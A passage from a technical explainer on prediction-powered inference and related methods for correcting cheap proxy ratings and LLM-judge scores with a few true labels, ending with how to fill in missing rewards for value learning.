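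The two traditions differ slightly in what they estimate. Survey statisticians usually want the average of a fixed population, such as these 10,000 calls. Prediction-powered inference treats the calls as a sample from everything the policy might produce, which is the right target for a company deciding whether to keep the policy. With 200 labels out of 10,000, the choice hardly matters, since the typical error is 0.56 points for the fixed population and 0.57 for the policy.

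### Estimating the weight from the same labels

The company has to estimate λ\* before using it. It has plenty of ratings for estimating their standard deviation, but only the 200 labelled calls for estimating how ratings and true scores vary together. Those are the same calls whose average the company is trying to correct. *PPI++* describes confidence sets that "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data", but the guarantee holds only in the limit of many labels.

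Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out the cost for small samples. If the two signals follow a joint normal distribution and unlabelled data are unlimited, tuning λ on all n labels beats ignoring the proxy only when

|ρ| > 1/√(n − 2)

With 200 labels the threshold is 0.07, which the help line's ratings easily exceed, and estimating λ raises the variance by only about 1%. With 20 labels the threshold is 0.24. Below it, random error in the estimate of λ adds more variance than the proxy removes.

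Reusing the labels also distorts the confidence interval. The usual variance formula treats the estimated λ as if it were known in advance. Mani and colleagues proved that this formula always gives a narrower interval than the labels alone, even when the proxy is pure noise. In a test on protein data with 20 labels and a proxy that correlated at 0.81, these intervals contained the true average 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone.

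The remedy is cross-fitting, in which the company estimates λ on one half of the labelled calls, applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. This estimate is unbiased, whereas the single-sample version has a small bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. However, cross-fitting raises the threshold to 1/√(n/2 − 2) in the normal case, which is 0.10 for 200 labels and 0.35 for 20. In the protein test, reusing all the labels tended to give a smaller mean squared error, so cross-fitting matters most to someone who needs a valid confidence interval. With either version, the interval relies on a normal approximation, for which Merad and colleagues suggest at least 50 labels. With fewer, they recommend the bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on many random resamples of the data.

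### What the correction assumes

The argument for unbiasedness assumed only that the labelled calls are a random sample of the calls in question. Suppose supervisors instead send the expert the calls that led to complaints. Ratings on those calls will be lower than usual, and the formula will adjust for that, but only to the extent set by λ. The calls may also be worse than their ratings indicate. Song and colleagues found that every method they tried, including the plain average of the labels, was biased when the chance of a label depended on the true score in ways the recorded data didn't capture. The company can't detect this bias from the labelled calls alone, so it has to know how it chose them.

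Timing can break the assumption too. If the expert scored calls in March and the company applies the correction to ratings from June, callers may have become harder to please. Merad and colleagues think practitioners violate the assumption of no shift between labelled and unlabelled data more often than any other, typically because they collected the labels first.

Comparing two policies requires a separate correction for each, with enough labels under both. The apologetic script, for example, lowers the average true score from 70 to 69 while raising the average rating from 72 to 74. Suppose the company pools its labelled calls from both scripts, computes one average residual and adds it to both rating averages. The correction cancels when the company subtracts one script's estimate from the other's, so the new script still appears to be 2 points better when it is 1 point worse. Mozer shows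 that the bias of such a comparison equals the difference between the two groups' average residuals, here −2 − (−5) = 3 points. Collecting more labels doesn't reduce this bias.

When two policies can handle the same cases, as two language models can answer the same questions, Gao and colleagues apply the correction to the differences between their scores. For each question, they subtract one model's true score from the other's to get Y, and do the same with the automatic scores to get F. The relevant correlation is then between these two sets of differences. On six sets of machine translations, this paired design was generally more efficient than scoring the two systems on separate texts.

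The last assumption concerns proxies that the company builds itself. A rating exists before the expert hears the call, but a reward model has to learn from true scores, and a company with only 200 of them will be tempted to use the same scores for both training and correction. If the model memorizes all 200, its residuals on the labelled calls are zero. At λ = 1 the correction is then also zero, and the company reports the model's average prediction for the other 9,800 calls unchecked. The confidence interval will also be far too narrow, because zero residuals make the proxy look nearly perfect. Milder overfitting causes smaller versions of both problems. In an experiment that predicted house prices from satellite images, Song and colleagues found that reusing the training data made the intervals too narrow and lowered their coverage.

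Cross-fitting also solves this problem. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) splits the data at random into five parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the other four, so no call's true score influences its own prediction. If a training set has too few labels, the program stops with an error instead of fitting on all the data, which would bring the problem back. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) covers teams that train their predictor only once, on a random part of the labelled data. The dependence between training and correction then remains, and the variance estimate has to account for it.

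### When some calls are likelier to get a label

A company may want to label some kinds of call more often than others. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 calls ended with a technician's visit and 8,000 did not, and the expert scores 100 of each, so a technician call has a 5% chance of receiving a true score and any other call has a 1.25% chance. If ratings run 5 points too high on technician calls and 1.25 points too high on the rest, they run 2 points too high overall. The plain average of the 200 gaps would be about 3.1 points, because technician calls make up half of the labelled sample but only a fifth of all calls. Subtracting that average from the mean rating would give an estimate more than a point too low.

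The solution is to divide each labelled call's contribution by its label probability π_i:

corrected estimate = (1/M) Σ_i [ λF_i + (S_i/π_i)(Y_i − λF_i) ]

The sum runs over all M = 10,000 calls, and S_i is 1 if the expert scored call i and 0 otherwise. S_i/π_i is 1 on average, so each bracket has expected value λF_i + Y_i − λF_i = Y_i for any probabilities and any λ. In the example, each scored technician call represents 20 calls and each of the other scored calls represents 80. The weighted average gap is (100 × 20 × 5 + 100 × 80 × 1.25)/10,000 = 2 points, the correct value. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) applies the same kind of weighting to opinion surveys, where some people are more likely than others to be sampled.

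This is the estimate that came out of missing-data research, under the name augmented inverse-probability weighting. It needs every call to have some chance of a label, because no weight can make up for a kind of call that the expert never hears. Very small probabilities are also a problem, since a few heavily weighted calls can then dominate the result. (Well-chosen unequal probabilities can lower the variance, which is a reason to use them in the first place.)

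If the company didn't set the label probabilities itself, it has to estimate them from recorded features of the calls. If those features capture everything that links being labelled to the true score, the corrected score estimate is *doubly robust*. With λ = 1 and a proxy that predicts the true score from the same features, it converges on the right answer if either the label probabilities or the predictions are correct. Song and colleagues warn that the standard version, which uses one constant label probability, lacks this protection.

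The bracket is also useful on its own because it gives each call a score whose expected value is the true score. Suppose the expert scores each call with 2% probability, and one call has a true score of 70 and a proxy rating of 72. Without the proxy (λ = 0), the call counts as 70/0.02 = 3,500 if the expert scores it and 0 if not. With λ = 1, it counts as 72 − 2/0.02 = −28 if the expert scores it and 72 if not. Both average 70, but the score with λ = 1 varies far less.

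### Several signals

The company may have more than one proxy. Suppose a language model also grades every transcript, and its grades correlate at 0.7 with the true scores and at 0.4 with the ratings. If the company gives each proxy its own λ, ρ² in the variance formula becomes R², the share of the variance in true scores that the best linear combination of proxies explains. Here R² is 0.61. The typical error falls to 0.45 points, and the 200 labels are worth about 500, compared with 385 with only the model's grades and 309 with only the ratings.

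*Surrogate-Powered Inference* (2025) develops this approach for any number of proxies. If all the weights are zero, its estimate is the one from labels alone, so with the ideal weights an extra proxy can't make the estimate worse. But the company must estimate every weight from the same 200 labels, and each additional weight adds some error of the kind that Mani and colleagues measured for a single λ.

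Often the better proxies cost more, and the company can afford them on only some of the calls. Suppose a trained reviewer can read 2,000 of the transcripts, including the 200 that the expert scored. The company can correct the ratings with the reviewer's scores and correct the reviewer's scores with the expert's:

estimate = average of λ′R over 8,000 calls with ratings only
 + average of (λA − λ′R) over 1,800 calls with a review as well
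 + average of (Y − λA) over the 200 calls with a true score

R is the rating, A is the reviewer's score and Y is the expert's score. In expectation, the λ′R terms in the first two lines cancel, as do the λA terms in the last two, which leaves the average true score. If the reviewer's scores have the same standard deviation of 10 and correlate at 0.9 with the expert's and 0.6 with the ratings, the best weights give a typical error of 0.35 points. Averaging about 800 expert labels would give the same error. Without the ratings, the equivalent number of labels would be about 740, so the ratings add little once a good reviewer is available.

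Paul Christiano proposed such a chain in February 2016, three months before his essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In his version, a learner predicts each signal from signals that are easier to obtain, and correction terms reduce the variance of the final estimate. He claimed that intermediate signals can only help. This is true for an average if three conditions hold.

The learner must be able to give a signal little or no weight. If the weights were fixed at 1 and a reviewer's scores had a correlation of only 0.3 with the expert's, the last line of the formula would by itself have a variance of 0.7, more than the 0.5 from using only the labels. The learner must also know the right weights or have enough labels to estimate them well.

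Finally, the intermediate signal should reduce error more than spending the same money on true scores would. If a review costs a tenth as much as an expert's score, the company could buy 200 more true scores instead of the 2,000 reviews. With 400 true scores and the ratings, its typical error would be 0.40 points, more than with the chain, so the reviewer is worth hiring. If a review costs a fifth as much as an expert's score, the company could instead buy 400 more true scores and bring the error down to 0.33, slightly better than the chain.

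### Dividing a budget among signals

The best division of a budget depends on how all the signals correlate and what each combination costs. In *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) turned this into an optimization problem that standard software can solve. For every subset of signals (the rating alone, the rating and the review together, and so on), the solution gives the number of episodes on which to collect that subset and the weights for the results. These choices minimize the variance while keeping the estimate unbiased and the total cost within the budget. The chain above and the version with one λ per proxy are both special cases.

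If the variances and correlations are known, no other method with the same budget, even a biased or nonlinear one, has a lower worst-case mean squared error than this one across all the distributions that share them. Otherwise, the user has to estimate them from episodes on which every signal is available. Cowen-Breen and colleagues bounded the loss from errors in these estimates, and found that it helped to use an estimate designed for small samples, which pulls extreme values toward the middle.

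The method was tested on three tasks in which language models grade other models' work. Each test started with 250 fully labelled examples and a budget for further automatic grades. The method had a lower mean squared error than every alternative tested, at every budget.

The first task was to estimate how often people prefer one chatbot's answers to another's, with a smaller and a larger Gemini model as graders. Of the simpler methods, using the smaller model alone was best on a small budget and combining both models was best on a large one. The larger model alone was never the best choice. Its verdicts cost more than the smaller model's and correlated no better with people's preferences.

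In the second task, a single model judged whether mathematical solutions contained an error, after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words of reasoning. Longer reasoning raised the correlation between its verdicts and the right answers but did not generally reduce the bias. The correction removes a constant bias, and the remaining error depends on the correlation, so someone choosing a grader for its low bias could have picked the wrong one. With large budgets, the optimization produced something close to Christiano's chain by itself, using verdicts from shorter reasoning to correct those from longer reasoning.

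The third task measured how many statements in 524 computer scientists' biographies agreed with known facts. The graders were groups of up to three copies of a cheap model that debated for one or two rounds. The "true" labels came from a majority vote of a stronger model, which earlier work had found to agree with people over 95% of the time, so this test shows how well the method recovers that model's majority vote. With large budgets, the 95% intervals contained the target about 94% of the time. This small shortfall arose because Cowen-Breen and colleagues used the same 250 labels to choose the weights and to compute the estimate, which caused an error that became noticeable once the cheap grades removed most of the other variance. The shortfall disappeared when the number of labels grew in proportion to the budget.

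## How many labels a proxy can save, and when to accept bias

With 200 true scores and 10,000 ratings, the company can estimate the average true score as accurately as with about 309 true scores alone. Ratings on a million more calls would raise that figure only to about 312. To do much better, the company has to collect more true scores, find a better proxy or accept some bias.

### The variance that ratings can't remove

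As the number of unlabelled calls grows, the variance of the corrected estimate falls towards a floor:

Var → S/n, where S = σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)

S is the part of the true scores' variance that the proxy can't predict. On the help line, S is 100 × 0.64 = 64, so the floor is 64/200 = 0.32, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.57 points. Extra ratings can't lower the floor, because they add information only about the predictable part, whose average the company already knows almost exactly.

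So n labels with a proxy are worth at most n/(1 − ρ²) labels without one, and the proxy saves at most a fraction ρ² of the labels. With the ratings, 128 true scores can be worth as much as 200 without them.

| Correlation with true score | Largest share of labels saved | What 200 labels are worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 220 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 312 |
| 0.71 | 50% | 400 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 1,053 |
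| 0.99 | 98% | 10,050 |

Gao and colleagues use this relation to choose among automatic metrics for comparing translation systems. For each pair of systems, they square the correlation between the human and automatic score differences, then average over all pairs. A metric with an average of 0.4 lets an evaluator reach the same accuracy with about 40% fewer human judgments.

A company can sometimes lower S without a better proxy, because ρ measures only how well a straight line fits. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a grader that sorts items into three categories, 1, 2 and 3. In the most uneven version, the categories' average true scores are 1, 2 and 9, and the scores within each have a variance of 1. The best straight line through those averages leaves S = 3. Predicting each item from its own category's average leaves S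 = 1, so the same labels are worth up to three times as much. When both scores are yes or no, a straight line always fits the two averages exactly, and the paper shows that the corrected estimate with the best λ is already as precise as a large sample allows.

Rescaling or shifting the proxy doesn't help, because neither changes the correlation. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) proved in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* that this remains true when a team learns the rescaling from related tasks. Learning a curve from those tasks can help, though, and doesn't use up the few labels available for the task in question. They applied this to an audit of how much chatbots' answers to election questions changed when the prompt described a different kind of user. For each comparison, they learned the curve from other comparisons and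 corrected the result with that comparison's own human labels. This narrowed the confidence intervals substantially when labels were scarce, and the intervals did not depend on the tasks being alike.

### A judge no better than the model it grades

A language model that judges a new model's answers is often weaker than the model it grades. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that such a judge can at most halve the number of true labels needed.

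In this setting, each answer has a true score of 1 (right) or 0 (wrong), and the judge also scores it 1 or 0. The evaluator has true scores for a random sample of answers and the judge's scores for many more. The theorem assumes that the judge is correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are.

In the first part of the proof, Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased estimator that uses only the scores, and not the content of the questions, can have a lower variance than the corrected estimate with the best λ. They use the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimators. In the second part, they show that a weak judge leaves S large.

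Suppose the evaluator replaces each verdict by r, the share of answers with that verdict that are truly right. Among those answers the true score has a variance of r(1 − r), and S is the average of this quantity. Now imagine guessing each true score with a coin that lands on "right" with probability r. The guess is wrong with probability 2r(1 − r), so the coin's error rate is 2S. Dorner and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, this error rate is at least the model's own error rate, 1 − b, where b is the share of the model's answers that are right. Therefore S is at least (1 − b)/2. The total variance of the true scores is b(1 − b), which gives

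S/σ_Y² ≥ 1/(2b) ≥ 1/2

At least half of the variance remains unpredictable, so each label is worth at most two.

For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. The judge rejects all 10 wrong answers but also 10 right ones, so its verdicts are also correct 90% of the time. Every accepted answer is right, and so are half of the rejected ones. This gives S = 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The total variance is 0.09, so each label is worth 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8 labels without the judge. This factor approaches 2 only as the accuracy of both the model and the judge approaches 100%.

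Many judges do worse than this. Suppose a judge answers yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy, and its answers serve as the answer key. One model gets 85% right and another 95%, and both are right wherever the judge is. The first model scores 95% against the judge's key and the second scores 85%, because the key counts every error they share with the judge as correct. True labels can repair the ranking, but here the judge multiplies the value of each label by at most 1.125.

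A judge can agree with the true scores on most answers and still save no labels, because the savings depend on correlation. If a model is right 95% of the time and a judge accepts a random 95% of its answers, the verdicts are correct on 90.5% of answers and have no bias on average, but they are uncorrelated with the true scores.

Dorner and colleagues then calculated the best possible savings from real scores. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, the savings factor stayed below 2, and often well below it, except when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers, GPT-4 judged six chatbots, and the factor was close to 2 for some but always below it. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the factor stayed below 2 even when the strongest model tested judged the weakest. Savings improved when the researchers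 used the judge's probability for each answer instead of a yes or no. With Llama 3.1 405B as judge, the factor then slightly exceeded 2 for a model 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5.

A judge that is more accurate than the model can exceed this limit. If it makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε below 1, the bound rises to 2/ε, so a judge with a quarter of the model's mistakes could make each label worth up to eight. A judge can be better than the model when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, when developers have plenty of data to train a specialized judge, or when they evaluate a cheap, weak model. A judge could also be weaker overall but stronger on some subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, though, the factor never exceeded 2 on any of MMLU's 57 subjects. The theorem depends on the judge's accuracy relative to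 the model's, so it applies equally to the models of 2024 and 2026.

### Corrected judging against human labels alone

Some methods of correction waste part of what the judge offers, and can do worse than the human labels on their own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The human labels serve only to measure the judge's error rates. If the judge accepts a share q₁ of right answers, rejects a share q₀ of wrong ones, and accepts a share p of all answers, the estimated share of right answers is

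(p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Lee and colleagues asked when this estimate has a lower variance than averaging the same number of human labels, given unlimited verdicts from the judge. If q₀ and q₁ are equal, both must be at least about 85%. At 90%, the estimate has the lower variance when the true share is between about 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers. None met the condition, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that is easier to judge.

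With many labels, their condition is equivalent to ρ² ≥ 1/2. Together with the theorem of Dorner and colleagues, this means the method can't beat human labels alone if the judge is no more accurate than the model.

The corrected estimate with a tuned λ has no such threshold when labels are plentiful. Suppose half of the answers are right and the judge is correct on 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, which gives the help line's correlation of 0.6. With very many verdicts, 200 human labels then give the same precision as about 112 labels used alone if we apply the Rogan–Gladen method, 250 with λ = 1 and 312 with the best λ. Chen and colleagues proved that the three methods rank in this order for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, if the labels are a large random sample.

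One advantage of the Rogan–Gladen method is that it can use old labels even when the share of right answers changes, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the team measured these rates on an old set in which 75% of answers were right. The judge also accepts 75% of that set, so its average error is zero. In a new set where only 50% are right, the judge accepts 60%. The correction with λ = 1 subtracts the average error from the old set, so its estimate stays at 60% however many old labels the team has. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 50%. These rates may change if the new answers are longer or more persuasive. A team that can label a random sample of the new answers doesn't need to assume that the error rates stay the same.

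Tests with few labels show smaller gains than the formulas for good judges suggest. Chen and colleagues took between 414 and 494 real user votes for each of three pairs of chatbots and repeatedly kept a random 10% as labels. Two language models served as judges. The 90% confidence intervals had these average widths, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Correction | Interval width |
|---|---|
| Tuned λ | 0.27–0.30 |
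| λ = 1 | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

The judges were poor predictors of the votes. Using the error rates Chen and colleagues estimated, the formula ρ² gives savings of only about 2% to 22% of the labels. Every correlation is below about 0.5, the level at which λ = 1 begins to help. With only 41 to 49 labels, estimating λ also reduces the gain, as Mani and colleagues showed.

de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared prediction-powered inference with a related method, design-based supervised learning. They used language models to annotate four sets of short texts and then estimated regression coefficients from the annotations. On average, both methods came closer to the result from full expert labelling than a few expert labels did alone. Design-based supervised learning was better on average but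 less consistent from one dataset to another, so neither is a safe default for a small sample.

### Weighting the proxy by its bias

All the limits above apply to unbiased estimates. A company that accepts some bias can get below the floor by moving its estimate partway towards the average rating.

Suppose there are so many ratings that their average has almost no variance. The company then has two estimates of the average true score. The corrected estimate is unbiased and has variance S/n, while the average rating has bias B. If the company gives weight a to the corrected estimate and 1 − a to the average rating, the mixture has a bias of (1 − a)B and a variance of a²S/n:

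MSE(a) = (1 − a)²B² + a²S/n

Setting the slope, −2(1 − a)B² + 2aS/n, to zero gives the best weight, and putting that weight back into the formula gives the smallest error:

a\* = B²/(B² + S/n)

MSE(a\*) = a\* × S/n

Changing λ adds no bias, but lowering the weight a replaces some of the evidence from the true scores with evidence from the ratings. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derived this weight in *ABC-Align* for the gradients used to train a model, and the same algebra applies to a single average.

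On the help line, S/n is 0.32 and B is 2, so a\* is 4/4.32 = 0.93. The typical error falls from 0.57 to 0.54 points, which hardly justifies the extra work. If the bias were only 0.4 points, a\* would be 0.16/0.48 = 0.33 and the typical error would be 0.33 points. The company would need nearly 600 labels to get that accuracy from the corrected estimate.

### A bias too small to measure

To use the formula, the company needs to know the bias B. It can estimate B from the average gap on its 200 labelled calls, with a standard error of 0.63 points, or by subtracting the corrected estimate from the average rating, with a standard error of 0.57. Either way, it can't reliably tell a bias of 0.4 from none, and a standard test on the 200 gaps would detect a bias of that size only about one time in ten. Detecting it four times in five would take about 3,900 labels, and with that many the corrected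 estimate would have a typical error of just 0.13.

The company could still use the measured bias in place of B in the formula. The last column below gives the resulting typical error, assuming normally distributed errors and very many ratings. The corrected estimate has an error of 0.57 in every row.

| True bias | Best weight a\* | Error with the best weight | Error with a weight from the measured bias |
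|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The measured weight helps when the bias is below about 0.8 points and hurts above that. More labels wouldn't remove the problem, because the error in measuring the bias shrinks only as fast as the range of biases where mixing helps. Mani and colleagues cite earlier research that found the same problem. Methods that mix biased and unbiased estimates do badly when the bias is about 1/√n times the data's standard deviation.

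Knowledge from outside the sample can make the mixture worthwhile. A company that knew the size and direction of the bias exactly would subtract it. Suppose instead that the company has scored thousands of calls under each of many earlier scripts. Ratings ran about 2 points too high every time, and the excess varied between scripts with a standard deviation of 0.4. For a similar new script, the company can subtract 2 points from the ratings and use 0.4² in place of B². The typical error, averaged over such scripts, is then 0.33 points.

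A new script that isn't similar can mislead the company. The apologetic script has a true average of 69 and an average rating of 74, so after the subtraction its ratings are still 3 points too high. With a weight of one third on the corrected estimate, the company would on average estimate this script's value as 69 + ⅔ × 3 = 71. It would estimate the old script at its true value of 70, and so choose the worse script. The corrected estimates alone would average 69 for the apologetic script and 70 for the old one.

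Someone who needs a guarantee, such as a regulator who wants a valid 95% confidence interval, gives up most of the gain. With a bias of 0.4 and a weight of one third, the usual formula gives an interval of ±0.37 points instead of ±1.11. But the mixture is centred 0.27 points from the truth, so the interval contains the right answer only about 71% of the time, and with a bias of 2 points it would almost never contain it.

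A valid interval has to allow for the largest bias that could be present. If the company has good independent grounds to rule out a bias above 0.4 points, an interval of about ±0.58 is wide enough, which is roughly half the width of the unbiased one. If the 200 labels are its only evidence, accepting bias doesn't narrow the interval. The average true score equals the average rating minus the bias, so if the company knows the bias only to within 1.1 points, its estimate of the average true score is no more precise than that.

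## Learning values state by state when most rewards are missing

A corrected average measures how well the company's current policy does over all calls. To improve the policy, the company has to know which action is better in a given state, and 200 true scores leave few for each combination of state and action. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 calls reach a point where two restarts have failed. The operator asks for a third restart in 500 of them and books a technician in the other 500. With true scores for 2% of calls, each group has about 10, and the difference between the two groups' average scores has a standard error of more than 4 points.

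### The Bellman update

Most value learning rests on an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The value of an action equals the reward it brings now plus the value of the state it leads to:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions available there, and γ is the discount factor, which is usually just below 1 but can be 1 on the help line. A learner that only evaluates a fixed policy replaces the maximum with the value of that policy's next action.

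Q-learning, a standard algorithm, starts with rough guesses and adjusts them after every observed step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The sum r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) is the *target*, and α sets how far the estimate moves towards it. With α = 0.1, an estimate of 60 and a target of 70, the new estimate is 61. Each update needs a state, an action, a next state and a reward. An unlabelled call to the help line lacks only the final reward, because the reward at every earlier step is known to be zero.

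### What unlabelled calls teach about transitions

Suppose a third restart fixes the connection 20% of the time, and otherwise the operator books a technician. Calls that a restart fixes have an average true score of 75, calls that end with a technician's visit have an average of 65, and scores within each kind have a standard deviation of 9 points. The true values are then

Q(third restart) = 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 65 = 67

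Q(technician) = 65

A learner that averages the 10 or so true scores in each group estimates this 2-point difference with a standard error of 4.2 points. Using the Bellman equation, the learner can instead write the difference as 0.2 × (75 − 65) and estimate each part from different calls. It estimates the 75 from every labelled call that a restart fixed and the 65 from every labelled call that ended with a technician, whatever happened earlier in the call. If restarts fixed 3,000 of the 10,000 calls and 2,000 ended with a technician, the two averages use about 60 and 40 true scores. The learner estimates the 20% from all 500 third restarts, labelled or not. The standard error of the difference falls to 0.41 points, without using the ratings. It would have been 1.3 points if the learner had estimated the 20% from only the 10 labelled third restarts.

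This works only if the state records everything that affects later rewards. Suppose the expert deducts 3 points when a technician is booked after a failed third restart. The third restart is then worth 67 − 0.8 × 3 = 64.6, and booking a technician instead is the better choice. A learner that treats all technician bookings as one state would still choose the restart. The company can treat bookings that follow a third restart as a separate state, but there are only 400 of them, and only about 8 of them have true scores.

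### Four ways to fill in a missing reward

When a step has no true reward, the learner can drop it, enter zero, enter the prediction r̂ of a reward model, or enter a corrected value. The corrected value is the one behind the corrected average (with λ = 1), applied to a single step:

r̃ = r̂ + (L/p)(r − r̂)

L is 1 if the step has a true reward and 0 if not, and p is the label probability.

For one action in one state, let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the true reward, and let n be the number of times the learner has seen that action there. The predictions have variance σ̂² and are b points too high on average, and m is the mean squared residual. The first three methods use the true reward wherever it is available. The last column applies the formulas to an action with 500 calls, p = 0.02, an average true score of 70, and a reward model based on the ratings. The model's residuals have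 the usual standard deviation of 8 points, but its predictions for this action are 3 points too high on average.

| Treatment | Bias | Variance of the average | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the step | 0 | σ²/(pn) | 3.2 |
| Enter zero | −(1 − p)μ | [pσ² + p(1 − p)μ²]/n | 68.6 |
| Enter r̂ | (1 − p)b | [pσ² + (1 − p)σ̂² + p(1 − p)b²]/n | 3.0 |
| Enter r̃ | 0 | [σ² + m(1 − p)/p]/n | 2.7 |

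To derive the last variance, rewrite the corrected value as the true reward plus an error:

r̃ = r + (L/p − 1)(r − r̂)

If labels are random, L/p − 1 has an average of zero, so the error adds no bias. Its variance is p(1 − p)/p² = (1 − p)/p. The added variance is therefore

((1 − p)/p) × E[ (r − r̂)² ]

At p = 0.02 the multiplier is 49. The mean squared residual over all calls is 64, so each corrected entry has an added variance of 49 × 64 = 3,136, on top of the true scores' own variance of 100. The total is 3,236, so the average over 10,000 calls has a variance of 0.324, the same as the corrected average had. The formula fails when p = 0, so it can't help with rewards that nobody can observe.

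Individual corrected entries can be extreme. If the model predicts 72 and the expert gives 64, the corrected entry is 72 − 8/0.02 = −328. With α = 0.1, that entry alone would lower an estimate of 70 to about 30. A learner that uses corrected entries needs small steps, large batches, or a way to average the entries before learning from them.

The correction is also less useful for a single action than for the whole policy, because it uses only that action's 10 labels, while the reward model uses all 200. In the example, using r̂ alone gives a smaller error when the model is within about 2.7 points of the truth for that action. With 5,000 calls, which give about 100 labels for the action, this threshold falls to 0.8 points. A sensible compromise is to correct the predictions for groups of states large enough to contain a few dozen labels each.

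### When entering zero works

If every step has the same probability p of a label, filling in missing rewards with zero preserves the ranking of the actions, which is all a learner needs, even though zero looks like the worst choice in the table. The average entry is p times the true reward, so with p = 0.02 all values shrink to 2% of their true size and their order doesn't change.

The trouble is noise. With zeros entered, the third restart has an average of 1.34 and the technician 1.30. Scaled back up, their difference has a standard error of about 30 points, against 4.2 for dropping the unlabelled calls, because most of the variation now comes from which calls the expert happened to score. If the company first subtracts 66 from every true score, the standard error returns to 4.2. Zero is then a fair guess for an unlabelled call, whereas on the original scale it stands for a disastrous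 one. (Subtracting a constant is harmless here because each call has only one reward. If every step had one, it would change how the learner values longer calls.)

Filling in missing rewards with zero is reasonable in tasks where most rewards really are zero, such as when a robot earns 1 for success and 0 otherwise. It can also work when the labelled episodes show good behaviour and the unlabelled ones mostly poor behaviour, because a wrong zero then discourages actions for which the learner has little evidence anyway. An unlabelled step can still gain value through the Bellman update if it leads to a state from which a labelled episode went on to succeed.

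Unequal label probabilities can reverse the ranking of outcomes. If the expert listens to 5% of technician calls and 1.25% of the rest, the average entry is 0.05 × 65 = 3.25 for technician calls and 0.0125 × 75 = 0.94 for calls that a restart fixed. The learner would prefer technician calls, the worse outcome, because the expert listens to them more often.

*Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) compared several uses of zeros on a simulated robot arm with four tasks, such as putting an object into a box. The arm learned from a fixed log of about 8,000 episodes per task, with no new trials. Half of the log was set aside for learning rewards. For most methods, the only supervision was a random sixteenth of the successful episodes in that half, which came to between 181 and 371 per task.

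The simplest method assigned a reward of 1 to every step of these demonstrations and 0 to every other step. It did well on the box task but worse than imitating the demonstrations on inserting and sliding objects. Imitation there reached only a third to two thirds of the score achieved with true rewards. A reward model trained on the same labels, with adjustments for successes that had been labeled 0, clearly improved on imitation.

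The likely reason is that the log contains many nearly identical successes, some marked 1 and most marked 0. The simplest method keeps those contradictory marks. A reward model has to make similar predictions for similar camera images, so it assigns part of the reward to an unlabelled success and almost none to images that never occur in a success.

Marking a whole demonstration as successful still mislabels its early steps, when the robot has achieved nothing. Konyushkova and colleagues therefore labelled the steps of each demonstration 0 up to a fixed time and 1 afterwards. They trained one reward model on each half of the data, used each to relabel the other half, and repeated this several times. The resulting policies were consistently among the best, and on some tasks came close to those trained on true rewards. They also performed well despite considerable error in the reward models.

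### How small reward errors become large value errors

That tolerance has limits when a task is long. If the reward model is wrong by the same amount e at every step, the value function adds up all the errors:

e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step adds up to an error of 1.0 in the value. If the error is the same everywhere and the task never ends, all values shift by the same amount and the ranking of actions stays the same. The ranking can change when the model overestimates rewards along one path and underestimates them along another.

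If no reward is wrong by more than e, the policy that looks best may be overvalued by up to e/(1 − γ), and the policy that is actually best may be undervalued by as much. The true value of the policy that looks best is therefore at most 2e/(1 − γ) below that of the best policy. In this example, that bound is 2.0.

Errors that vary independently from step to step largely cancel. If each error has a standard deviation of 0.01, their discounted sum has a standard deviation of 0.01/√(1 − γ²), or about 0.07 when γ = 0.99. A reward model's errors are usually more harmful because the model makes the same mistake every time a similar state comes up.

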